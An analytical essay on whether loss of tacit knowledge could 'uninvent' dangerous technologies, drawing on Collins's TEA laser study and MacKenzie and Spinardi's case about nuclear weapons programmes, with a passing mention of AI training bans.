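# Loss of Tacit Knowledge as a Way of Uninventing Dangerous Technology

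## What tacit knowledge is and what it would mean to uninvent a technology

People might lose the ability to build a dangerous technology through the loss of tacit knowledge. Many of the skills needed to build a complex machine are held by the people who make it and aren't recorded in their documents. If those people stop working and die without training successors, anyone who later wants the machine has to work much of it out again. In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used this argument to challenge the common view that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented. A long ban on training the most capable AI models would raise the question of whether the skills for training them could be lost in the same way.

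### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge put into words, symbols, diagrams or code, so that others can copy it without the author's help. Wiring diagrams and computer programs are examples. Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but have not fully written down, and perhaps could not. They gain it by practice or by working with someone who already has it. Know-how is all the explicit and tacit knowledge a group needs to make a technology work.

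The term "tacit knowledge" goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. The introductory article *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* traces his best-known line, "we can know more than we can tell", to his book *The Tacit Dimension*. The usual example is riding a bicycle. Polanyi (1962) observed in *Tacit Knowing* that a cyclist may ride perfectly well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance. He argued that the rider attends to the ride as a whole and merely relies on the muscular movements that make it up, and that turning his full attention to those movements would leave him unable to ride.

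Polanyi considered two objections. The first was that motion studies can identify the movements in a skill, so the skill may be describable after all. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can do this, but replied that the rider knew how to make the movements before anyone had studied them, and that someone who learns them one by one must still discover the knack of combining them. The second objection was that people teach skills all the time. Polanyi answered that a lesson succeeds only through the pupil's own effort to carry it out, which leads the pupil to something the teacher could not say. Polanyi thought the same of intellectual skills. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside.

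A tacit skill need not stay tacit for ever, but while it does, it lasts only as long as people practise it and pass it on. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* that explicit knowledge, by contrast, does not disappear once enough people have copies, barring a social catastrophe.

### Copying the TEA laser

The best-known evidence that even modern physics involves skills nobody can write down comes from the sociologist Harry Collins. In 1970, according to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins was wandering around the laboratories of the University of Essex looking for a master's thesis topic, and ended up writing about a group that was trying to replicate a new type of laser.

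This was the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser. Builders of gas lasers wanted to raise the gas pressure to get more power, but at higher pressures the electrical discharge tended to break down into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by using electrical pulses too short for an arc to form and sending them across the laser's axis instead of along it. It had a working device in early 1968 and announced it two years later, when the secrecy ended. The laser was small and inexpensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and somebody who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

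*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the technique for building the TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser and interviewed people at each, then did the same at the five North American laboratories involved in the transfer. Nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or a transfer of staff. Interviewees described two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device, and both failed.

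The learners often lacked mundane details. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A group that took this seriously could not do the machining, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000 as a result. Another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Another laser's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time thought insignificant. One group made what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up. The source laboratories could not have supplied a complete recipe, because they did not fully understand the device themselves; one builder had four contradictory theories of how it worked.

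This is good evidence of how the skill spread, but weaker evidence that it could not have spread any other way. Collins himself gave most of the reasons for caution. The laboratories were competing, and some deliberately held back details. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Collins also thought the case probably suited the argument unusually well because the field was new. Reinvention was also possible, since a British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced design. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to build from it when Collins wrote, though it had begun by telephoning the authors.

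The study is also limited as evidence about uninvention because nobody in it had lost a skill. Collins watched a skill spread between working laboratories over about eighteen months, and did not measure how long the learners would have needed with nobody to visit or telephone. A second case shows that delays can be long. Russian physicists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, roughly how slowly a vibration dies away in it, some twenty years before anyone in the West repeated the result in the summer of 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of that delay to tacit knowledge.

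### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

The definition of tacit knowledge covers both things that nobody has written down and things that nobody could write down. The difference matters for an argument about permanent loss, and Collins came to think that the earlier studies had not distinguished between them. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) separates three kinds of tacit knowledge.

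Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe with enough effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is the body's ability to do things, such as balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living among those who have it. The rules of a language are the standard example. Cycling through a town takes somatic knowledge to stay upright and collective knowledge to deal with the traffic.

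In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins describes relational knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the learner needs to hear. In principle, people could explain somatic knowledge too. Only collective knowledge resists explanation, as far as anyone can foresee. The three kinds feel alike to a learner because they all seem to require contact with someone who knows, and they mostly occur together. Collins now says that much of what the laser builders had to learn was relational. In a passage from the 2010 book, quoted in the blog post *Breaking News* (2011), Collins adds that the need for personal contact in teaching a skill is not evidence about the nature of the knowledge.

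This weakens any simple inference from the laser to uninvention. If most of the unwritten knowledge behind a technology is relational, people who want to preserve it can codify it (turn it into documents, software or machines), for example by questioning the staff and writing longer manuals. This may take very little writing, as a problem in Iran's centrifuge programme shows. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) reports that many of the centrifuges went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually discovered that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and that traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance a machine turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. The remedy was fabric gloves, and a one-line instruction to wear them would have saved the programme a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks.

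But someone has to notice that the line is missing. The Iranian engineers noticed because their machines broke, and the laser builders because their copies did not work and they could phone and ask. Experts are poor at listing what outsiders do not know, and often discover it only through an outsider's mistakes. A laboratory that writes manuals for colleagues who already know the work will probably leave gaps without noticing. Once the staff have died, newcomers can find those gaps only by failing. Any one piece of relational knowledge is therefore easy to write down, but a complete record is hard to produce. How much survives depends on whether anyone tests the documents on beginners while the experts are still there.

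Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, points out that secrets count as tacit only in relation to particular circumstances and relationships, and takes this as a sign that the line between tacit and explicit knowledge is less clear than in Collins's scheme. The difference between secret and tacit knowledge matters greatly for uninvention in practice, because a secret report in a locked archive survives the people who wrote it, unlike an unrecorded workshop habit.

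### Degrees of uninvention

People who argue about whether a technology can be uninvented often have different conditions in mind. We can distinguish four, each removing something the previous one left in place.

| Condition | What a would-be builder still has |
|---|---|
| No working copies exist | People who can build one, and their records |
| Nobody living can build one | Records good enough to build from |
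| The records no longer suffice to build one | Incomplete records, old artifacts, and the knowledge that it worked |
| Nobody knows that it is possible | Nothing |

The serious argument for uninvention is that a technology could reach the point where the records are no longer enough to recreate it. MacKenzie and Spinardi suppose that nobody designs or builds nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations. A state could still make the weapons afterwards, but not simply by copying the surviving artifacts, diagrams and instructions. It would have to repeat much of the original trial and error.

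They do not claim that the world would forget that nuclear weapons are possible. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, they accept that the physics in textbooks will not vanish. Later builders would therefore still know that a bomb can be built and roughly how, which one can call feasibility knowledge.

The death of a technology's last practitioner matters little if the records are complete, because a successor need only read them. If a large part of the know-how was tacit, the successor has to rediscover that part through research. Most of the dispute over uninvention is about how much of the know-how is tacit.

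Writers on disarmament use a comparable scale, which Ritchie (2023) discusses in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. It runs from dismantling every nuclear device while keeping everything else, including warhead components, to giving up the weapons and all means of producing them. Ritchie also distinguishes "adequate" irreversibility, which a state can increase by degrees, from "total" irreversibility, which no process can guarantee. A state determined to rearm whatever the time and cost will probably be able to. Lost know-how can at most contribute to adequate irreversibility. It lengthens the rebuilding time, from the decision to restore a capability to having it working, which gives others more chance to notice and respond.

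Flint knapping, the making of stone tools by striking flakes from a core, is a useful test because industrial societies lost it. Finished tools survived, so people knew it could be done, but the Paleolithic makers left no instructions. Archaeologists such as John Evans and Augustus Pitt-Rivers began trying to work out the methods more than 150 years ago, according to *Early Efforts in Experimental Archaeology*. In the early twentieth century, researchers at the University of California could also learn from Ishi, a Native Californian who had made such tools all his life and showed them how. Hundreds of people now knap flint, most of them as a hobby, and the skill takes many years of practice, as Olausson notes in *Experimental Flintknapping Replication*.

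By the definition above, flint knapping was uninvented in those societies and later reinvented, at least in part. MacKenzie and Spinardi add that nobody can be sure whether today's knappers have recovered the old skill or created a new one with similar results. That uncertainty matters to an archaeologist, but not to a government trying to rebuild a weapon, which needs a device that works, whether or not its technicians use the original techniques. The long recovery is also a poor guide to how quickly an urgent programme could recover a skill, because the people doing it were mostly scholars and amateurs with no deadline.

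### Prohibition, obsolescence and abandonment

Uninvention is the loss of the ability to build a technology. Prohibition removes permission to build it but, at least at first, leaves the ability intact. Obsolescence removes the reason to build it, because another device does the job better. Abandonment means that people have stopped making and using it, for whatever reason. Any of these can cause a hiatus, and a long enough hiatus may lead to uninvention, but a technology can be illegal, outdated and out of production while many people could still build it.

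A technology can be abandoned without being uninvented. Cyclists gave up the penny-farthing, the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s and 1880s, because it was hard to ride and dangerous to fall off. But museums keep examples, and a competent bicycle workshop could copy one, since building modern bicycles keeps most of the necessary skills in use.

The evolutionary biologist David Barash argues in an essay for Common Dreams, a progressive news site, that the debate about uninvention is beside the point. He concedes that nobody can "disinvent" nuclear weapons, but says this does not matter because most technologies disappear when people find them inefficient, unsafe or useless, even if the plans survive. His examples include the penny-farthing and the hand mortar, a seventeenth-century gun for firing grenades. A soldier had to light the grenade's fuse and push the grenade down the barrel before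 aiming, which could go wrong in many ways. Any army could have adopted the weapon, but it had a negligible effect on warfare, and no government had to outlaw it. Barash thinks nuclear weapons could disappear in the same way, even if people still remember how to make them.

The argument refutes the claim that a technology must remain in use because people know how to make it. But to support nuclear disarmament, it also needs the premise that nuclear weapons are nearly useless, which the governments that keep them for deterrence do not accept. Cyclists had no reason to go back to the penny-farthing once better bicycles existed, but a state that had given up nuclear weapons might want them again in a crisis, and it would then matter a great deal whether its engineers could still build them.

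The essay also mentions stone axes, which people gave up for metal ones while they still knew how to make stone tools. Societies that no longer needed this skill later lost it, without anyone planning it.

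## The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

The Harvard Nuclear Study Group, made up of prominent American defence scholars, compared the discovery of nuclear weapons with the discovery of fire and concluded that nobody could undo it. Even if governments destroyed every nuclear weapon, the group wrote, people would still know how to reinvent them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, questioned whether that knowledge would survive a long hiatus, and concluded that the hiatus would leave the weapons uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". They also published the argument as a book chapter, *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*.

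### The steps of the argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi do not number their premises, but the argument runs as follows:

1. Building a working nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
2. People can inherit that tacit knowledge only by working alongside those who already have it.
3. If nobody designs or makes the weapons for about two generations, the last people with the knowledge will be gone and will have left no successors.
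4. Surviving documents, diagrams and weapon parts cannot replace what those people knew.
5. Anyone who later wants the weapons will therefore have to reinvent them by trial and error.
6. Reinvention takes long enough for other countries to notice and respond.

The four premises above imply that nuclear weapons would have to be reinvented, but not that other countries would notice in time. That second claim depends on how long reinvention takes and how good intelligence agencies are, and a government deciding whether to disarm would probably care about it most.

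The second premise is about how tacit knowledge is passed on. A group without a teacher can still develop it on its own, as the builders of the first bomb must have. MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why recreating this knowledge should be easier than creating it the first time, but they name three practical reasons why it might be: later builders would know that the task is possible, could draw on skills from other industries, and might settle for a cruder weapon.

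The figure of two generations is an assumption, but a sensible one. A designer who finished training at thirty-five, just as the work stopped, could still answer questions at eighty, so the last experts might take forty-five years to disappear. Much of the knowledge could disappear sooner, because people lose skills they don't practise.

MacKenzie and Spinardi do not ask whether such a long hiatus is likely or desirable. They concentrate on atomic bombs because all mainstream hydrogen bombs rely on an atomic bomb. Most of their evidence supports the premises that weapons work needs tacit knowledge and that documents cannot replace it. This evidence comes from the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, interviews with weapons designers, and the history of later programmes.

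### How Los Alamos outgrew its plans

When Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, opened in 1943, the physics was already well advanced. The five lectures that the theorist Robert Serber gave the first recruits that April show that the basic idea of the bomb was essentially in place. The physicist Eugene Wigner thought a bomb would be easy to put together once the factories had produced enough plutonium, so he advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the laboratory.

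The laboratory's founders also expected a small job. In May 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. John Manley, who drew up the first plans that autumn, allowed for six theorists, twelve experimentalists, twenty assistants and five secretaries. Oppenheimer enlarged the plan only a little. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi.

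Some of the growth came from deciding to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of near the reactors that made it. But most of it, on their account, came from practical tasks that the physicists had thought would be simple. They had expected the armed forces to supply one major component, but had to design and test most of it themselves. The laboratory hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were good at handling tiny samples. In July 1944 an unexpected measurement forced it to abandon one of its planned designs, and others had to talk Oppenheimer out of resigning. The theorists' early work on the alternative design was too formal, and they reportedly got most of their intuitive grasp of the problem from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting British expert on fluid dynamics. The laboratory had been planned along the lines of a university physics department, but it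 became a large organisation of specialists with narrow tasks.

These figures show that the published physics of 1943 fell far short of what a laboratory needed to make a bomb, but not how much of the missing knowledge was tacit. The measurement that upset the plans in 1944 was an ordinary scientific fact that anyone who knew it could write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that Los Alamos might have lacked only explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering. They think the historical record suggests otherwise, but call this conclusion tentative because the historians who wrote that record were not asking about tacit knowledge.

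Los Alamos also suggests that a lost skill might not take very long to recover. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis (2013) points out that the first builders had no tacit knowledge of bomb-making. They acquired it on the job in about three years, although they had extraordinary resources. They also drew on skills they already had from experimental physics and chemistry, and in many cases from building amateur radios.

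### What weapons designers said about their work

By the 1980s, weapons designers had far more explicit knowledge, including decades of test results and computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines that simulated a weapon's behaviour. If explicit knowledge could ever be enough, it should have been enough by then. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. The interviews covered only unclassified matters and focused on how designers worked, not on the features of particular weapons.

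The designers said the programs were approximations and that using them well depended on judging when to trust them. Laboratories adjusted the programs to match the results of nuclear tests, and designers considered a prediction pretty good if the measured explosive power came within 25 per cent of it. Sometimes a program's prediction was right and nobody knew why. One designer tried to put all of this judgement into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

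New designers learned by working with senior ones, much as apprentices do. Interviewees said that even someone with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful, and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Few people reached that level. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the late-1980s total at about seventy, with some forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos. Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote that by 1995 the group was shrinking fast as senior people retired or left.

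This judgement was also partly collective. Senior colleagues reviewed every proposal closely before a design went into production, and one designer estimated that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a nuclear test. Losing a few dozen people would therefore also end this system of review, and hiring one or two survivors could not restore it.

Manufacturing raised similar problems. In a 1987 report to Congress, Livermore staff wrote that the documentation had never been exact enough to guarantee identical copies, and that production workers learned to make up for what it left out. Parts often arrived with small nicks and scratches, and designers had to decide which ones mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 requests for these decisions each month for each weapon system.

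This testimony calls for caution. Designers who say their judgement depends on nuclear testing are also making a case against a test ban, and the report to Congress was part of that political fight. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge the problem, but reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. They add that the computer specialists might have been expected to defend their programs as sufficient, but none did, and some gave good reasons for thinking them inadequate. These are fairly convincing answers to the charge of political bias, though everyone concerned still had some professional pride at stake. The sample also leaned towards senior people, since the interviewers began with well-known figures and found others through them, and they did not ask everyone the same questions.

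A larger difficulty is that all but the oldest interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons, with small margins for error. One of them described the physics of simpler weapons as "quite forgiving", and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the role of judgement with those weapons is more open to dispute. A country rebuilding its weapons in a hurry would presumably start with something simple. The wartime staff of Los Alamos built working bombs when nobody had even five years' experience of designing them. The interviews are therefore much better evidence that a modern arsenal could be uninvented than that a first, basic bomb could be. MacKenzie made a similar distinction in the London Review of Books in 1997, writing that after a couple of generations, re-creating the weapons would be significantly harder than people usually suppose, especially the small, sophisticated warheads that are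 relatively easy to deliver.

Similar evidence comes from the secret "Nth Country Experiment" at Livermore, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. The laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. As the article's title indicates, they succeeded. This counts against the idea that designing a basic weapon requires an apprenticeship with experienced designers. But the physicists only had to produce a design, and the troubles at Los Alamos had come largely from turning designs into devices.

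### The programmes that followed

MacKenzie and Spinardi used the history of other nuclear programmes to test whether documents are enough to build a bomb. If they are, later countries should have found the work much easier than the Americans did, particularly when they had a design to copy. If tacit knowledge matters, those countries should have had to repeat much of the work, and their copies should have differed somewhat from the originals. The table gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates for the five best-documented national programmes.

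| Country | Start of programme to first atomic test | Years | Close contact with earlier designers | Tried to copy an earlier design | Further years to first hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | 3 | No | No | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | 4 | No | Yes | 4 |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| France | 1955–1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it | 8 |
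| China | about 1955–1964 | 9 | No | No evidence of it | 3 |

India took about ten years to reach its first test, and South Africa about eight to produce its first weapon. Judging by the available dates, no later programme appears to have been as fast as the American one.

The Soviet Union began with stolen plans. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb. In the second half of 1945, the papers reached a small group under Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design effort, and the group decided that copying the American bomb would be safer than relying on their own design. Stalin gave the work enormous priority, yet it took four years. When Khariton asked for seventy people for the new design laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times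 that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. The scientists also had little experience of production, and in 1948 the laboratory brought in a senior mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy to run the engineering. The finished bomb was very close to the American one, but its builders did not regard it as identical.

However, repeated experiments are not always a sign of missing tacit knowledge. Anyone working from stolen papers has good reason to check them, since a mistake or deliberate falsehood could waste years of work. The Soviet Union also had to create an atomic industry in a country devastated by the war.

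More than twenty members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, in many parts of the laboratory. They had left their written records behind, but they compiled a manual from memory, which they hoped would spare Britain most of the laborious work. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principles clearly, but they knew much less about how to make some of the parts, because none of them had taken part in everything. In 1944, planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The British team solved some problems only at the last moment, and they changed the design twice, so the bomb was not the copy they had intended to build.

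Contact with experienced designers therefore did not make Britain faster than the Soviet Union, so the dates alone are a poor guide to the importance of tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that Britain had fewer resources for making the nuclear material, and that other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff. Both explanations are reasonable, but if resources and priorities could outweigh the help of twenty Los Alamos veterans, they could also explain much of the difference in how long other countries took. The British experience does suggest that a small group of veterans cannot carry the know-how of a laboratory of thousands.

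Some of France's scientists had taken part in the Manhattan Project, but they had worked on nuclear materials, not weapons design. In 1954 the government committed itself to building nuclear weapons, and the following year it opened two research centres. By 1957 the project employed more than 750 people, not counting those producing plutonium, and that number tripled in the next two years. Two members of the programme later described the bomb as largely an engineering problem.

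China took longer. The Soviet Union promised it a prototype in 1957 but broke the promise. Soviet advisers trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers and helped with reactors and other facilities, but their Chinese colleagues remembered the weapons specialists as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the advisers left in 1960, they shredded some of their papers, but not thoroughly enough to stop the Chinese from reading and using them. The effort involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who received basic training in finding and processing uranium.

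These histories partly support the premise that people pass on tacit knowledge by working together. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for important work. In their early years they sent their own scientists to foreign laboratories and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. But most of the South Africans' training was in peaceful technology, so they must have worked out much of the weapons technology for themselves.

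### The cases of Pakistan and Livermore

Nearly every country that developed nuclear weapons had to build an industry to supply the nuclear material while it was developing the weapon itself. The industry was usually much the larger job. In the Manhattan Project, the workforce that built the plutonium reactors peaked at 45,000, fifteen times the eventual technical staff of Los Alamos. The time from a programme's start to its first test may therefore reflect the industrial work more than the design work. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this. They say nobody can know how long the design work would have taken if the material had been available from the start, and they refuse to estimate it in months or years.

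Separating the effects would require a group with enough nuclear material, a proven design and no experience. Pakistan may have come close. American officials said that China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb China had already tested, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master it. One official reportedly compared the design to a cookbook, which does not guarantee a good cake on the first try. Dennis adds that, if news reports are right, China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and that this seems to have made very little difference to Pakistan's speed. This case is also among the least reliable, because Pakistan's programme was secret, the account comes from officials and journalists, and one source privately expressed doubt about it to MacKenzie and Spinardi.

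Livermore is much better documented. The laboratory opened in September 1952 and could draw on the American stock of nuclear material. Staff with the right clearances had full access to the diagrams and data from Los Alamos, but few of them had designed a nuclear weapon. The core of the laboratory was a group of about forty people from Berkeley, including about twenty physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Relations with Los Alamos were poor, which made it hard to learn from its staff in person.

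Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, both failed. The first explosion was so weak that the tower holding the device remained standing. Livermore staff tried to pull it down with a jeep, but photographers from Los Alamos took pictures of it first. Livermore's first hydrogen bomb test, in April 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected power. Its first successful test was in March 1955, two and a half years after the laboratory opened.

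Livermore's delay cannot have come from a shortage of nuclear material or documents. But Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos, and its first devices used an untried approach with which experienced designers might also have failed. The Soviet Union and Britain did try to copy, but they had to make the nuclear material. Only Pakistan may have tried to copy when it already had the material, and historians know too little about its case to settle the question.

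### Other explanations for the delays

Urgency and money also varied between programmes. The Americans believed they were in a race with Nazi Germany and spent accordingly, so it is not surprising that later peacetime programmes took longer. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* treats tacit knowledge as one obstacle among many, including bad management, a weak industrial base and a lack of motive. Japan, Sweden and Switzerland, for example, apparently explored nuclear weapons but did not go much further because they had no clear reason to.

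Montgomery also describes a case in which documents made things worse. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole plans for uranium-enrichment equipment from a European company. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and did not explain the original designers' choices. By one estimate that Montgomery cites, Pakistan needed six years to complete a design based on them, while countries that developed simpler equipment on their own took an average of two. This is good evidence that documents cannot replace the people who wrote them. But the faster progress of the countries without plans also suggests that reinvention need not be slow. Although those countries were not reinventing the same equipment, a newcomer who is free to choose an easier route does not need to recover the lost skill.

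The record of first tests challenges the argument more directly. If bomb-making depended heavily on skills that newcomers lacked, many first tests should have failed, yet those by countries other than the United States all seem to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that, on its face, this is evidence against a strong version of their view. They respond by pointing to how much work those countries had to do beforehand. Nuclear material was so expensive that no government wanted to waste it, so laboratories spent years on experiments without it before risking a full test, and their staff could make mistakes and learn from them during that time. On this account, tacit knowledge affects how long a country needs to prepare more than whether its first test succeeds. This is plausible, but it makes the argument once again depend entirely on the length of the programmes, where other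 explanations are hardest to exclude.

Hydrogen bombs fit the argument less well. Three of the four countries that followed the United States went from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb faster than it had, with China taking three years compared with the American seven. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge may matter more for a country's first bomb than for later steps. Their interviewees also had more confidence in explicit knowledge for the additional part of a hydrogen bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi offer other reasons for the slow American start, including opposition to the project and doubts about whether the early designs could work. Experts also disagree to some extent about whether the first Soviet and British tests in this category were true hydrogen bombs. And by the time these countries began, each already had a laboratory full of people who had built an atomic bomb. Their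 speed fits the view that tacit knowledge mattered and they had recently acquired it, but it is equally consistent with the task being easier.

MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that no single piece of evidence is compelling, but that the evidence as a whole supports them. This reply has some force because the pieces of evidence have different weaknesses. Soviet engineers, for example, had no stake in the American debate about a test ban, and the time needed to make plutonium cannot explain why a designer gave up writing a textbook. Together, the evidence makes it very likely that work on nuclear weapons involves tacit knowledge and that even good documents leave a lot to do. It does not show how many years losing that knowledge would add.

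### Whether others would notice in time

That number of years matters because MacKenzie and Spinardi think uninvention could help by slowing rearmament. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a physical system down and may make an unstable one more stable. In a world with open borders and good intelligence agencies, others might detect a country's attempt to rebuild an arsenal before it succeeded, especially if the country also had to produce new nuclear material. Dennis similarly calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, because it gives other governments time for diplomacy and economic pressure.

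One can write the claim as an inequality:

**R > D + A**

R is the time needed to rebuild the weapon, D is the time from the start of rebuilding until others detect it, and A is the time from detection until their response takes effect. If R is greater than D + A, the response takes effect before the weapon is rebuilt.

Suppose that R would be R₀ if the know-how had survived, and that its loss adds L years. The loss changes the outcome only when

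**R₀ ≤ D + A < R₀ + L**

The loss of know-how matters only if it delays rebuilding long enough for governments to detect and stop an effort that would otherwise have succeeded. For example, suppose that detection takes two years and the response another two. A country that could rebuild in three years would succeed, but if it first had to spend two years relearning lost skills, governments would have time to stop it. If they needed four years to respond instead of two, the country would succeed in either case.

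The delay also depends on which skills people have lost. A country can design a weapon while it builds the factories for the nuclear material, so the slower task largely determines the rebuilding time. If the factories take four years and the design takes two, a loss of know-how that doubles the design time adds nothing to the total. In that case, the judgement of weapons designers, on which the interviews concentrate, could disappear without delaying a new bomb, and lost skills in producing the material would matter more.

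Lost know-how can also make a weapons programme easier to detect. Carrigan notes that experienced staff may make a programme easier to hide, because they need fewer experiments and less material. A programme with inexperienced staff would therefore probably be easier to spot. In the London Review of Books, MacKenzie adds that sophisticated weapons need nuclear tests more than simple ones do, and that no country can test and keep its programme secret. So the loss of tacit knowledge may both increase R and reduce D.

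The record of detection is mixed. American intelligence followed South Africa's small, secret programme in reasonable detail, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi. In the late 1980s it underestimated how serious Iraq's nuclear ambitions were, despite plenty of evidence that the programme existed. MacKenzie and Spinardi add in a note that the political arrangements for stopping a programme are a different matter from detecting it. They say little about how long a response would take, which is one of the three quantities in the inequality.

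How long it takes to respond to a country that rearms depends on the kind of response. Some supporters of disarmament hope that states without nuclear weapons could still deter one another by being able to rebuild them, an idea called virtual deterrence. But Ford, in a paper quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back in the Bottle*, warns that relearning weapons design after a long absence can be terribly hard. If every former nuclear power has lost the same skills, countries that respond by rearming face the same delay as the one that broke the agreement, and they start later, so the advantage goes to whoever began first. The friction argument therefore works best when governments can respond without nuclear weapons, for instance with inspections, sanctions or conventional forces.

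The argument also depends on nobody having hidden a few weapons, since a country that had done so would not need to rebuild anything. MacKenzie replies in the London Review of Books that weapons need regular inspection and replacement parts. He thinks a realistic disarmament agreement would take about twenty years to carry out, and that a weapon left unattended for that long would not work properly. This makes a hidden arsenal less useful, but a country that cheated could presumably maintain one with a few trained technicians, which would also keep some of the tacit knowledge alive.

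MacKenzie and Spinardi do not think the loss of know-how would be enough on its own, and would combine it with strict control of nuclear materials and efforts to change what states believe to be in their interest. Ritchie later took a similar approach, treating the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole weapons complex, including its materials, its institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons.

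## Why rebuilding a weapon can be easier than inventing it

Later builders of nuclear weapons would know that a bomb is possible, could borrow skills from other industries and might accept a cruder weapon, so they need not put in as much effort as the first builders did. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi also consider whether they could buy machines to do what technicians once did by hand, but conclude that this helps less than one might expect.

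### Knowing that it can be done

News of nuclear fission reached American physicists around the start of 1939, but the government took nearly three years to decide that a bomb was worth pursuing. According to Dennis, the armed services had little interest in a weapon, although the Navy thought fission might power ships, and a committee set up by President Roosevelt achieved little. Vannevar Bush, who took over the work in June 1940, had the National Academy of Sciences form three committees in turn to study the question. Only the third said explicitly that the country might build a weapon within a reasonable time. Roosevelt gave his initial approval in October 1941.

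Since Hiroshima, no government has had to wonder whether an atomic bomb could be built. During the war, German and Soviet leaders doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending as much as the United States did. The American explosions of 1945 removed that doubt and, together with the perceived threat from the West, led the Soviet Union to expand a modest research effort into an all-out programme. Britain's test in 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could manage such a project, and China's test in 1964 had a similar effect in developing countries.

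Later builders also knew which routes had worked. The Manhattan Project produced two nuclear materials, uranium and plutonium, and developed two types of bomb. The American government disclosed in 1945 that it had made both materials, so the Soviet Union could safely concentrate on plutonium at first. Every country that built a hydrogen bomb after the Americans also began confident that it could be done.

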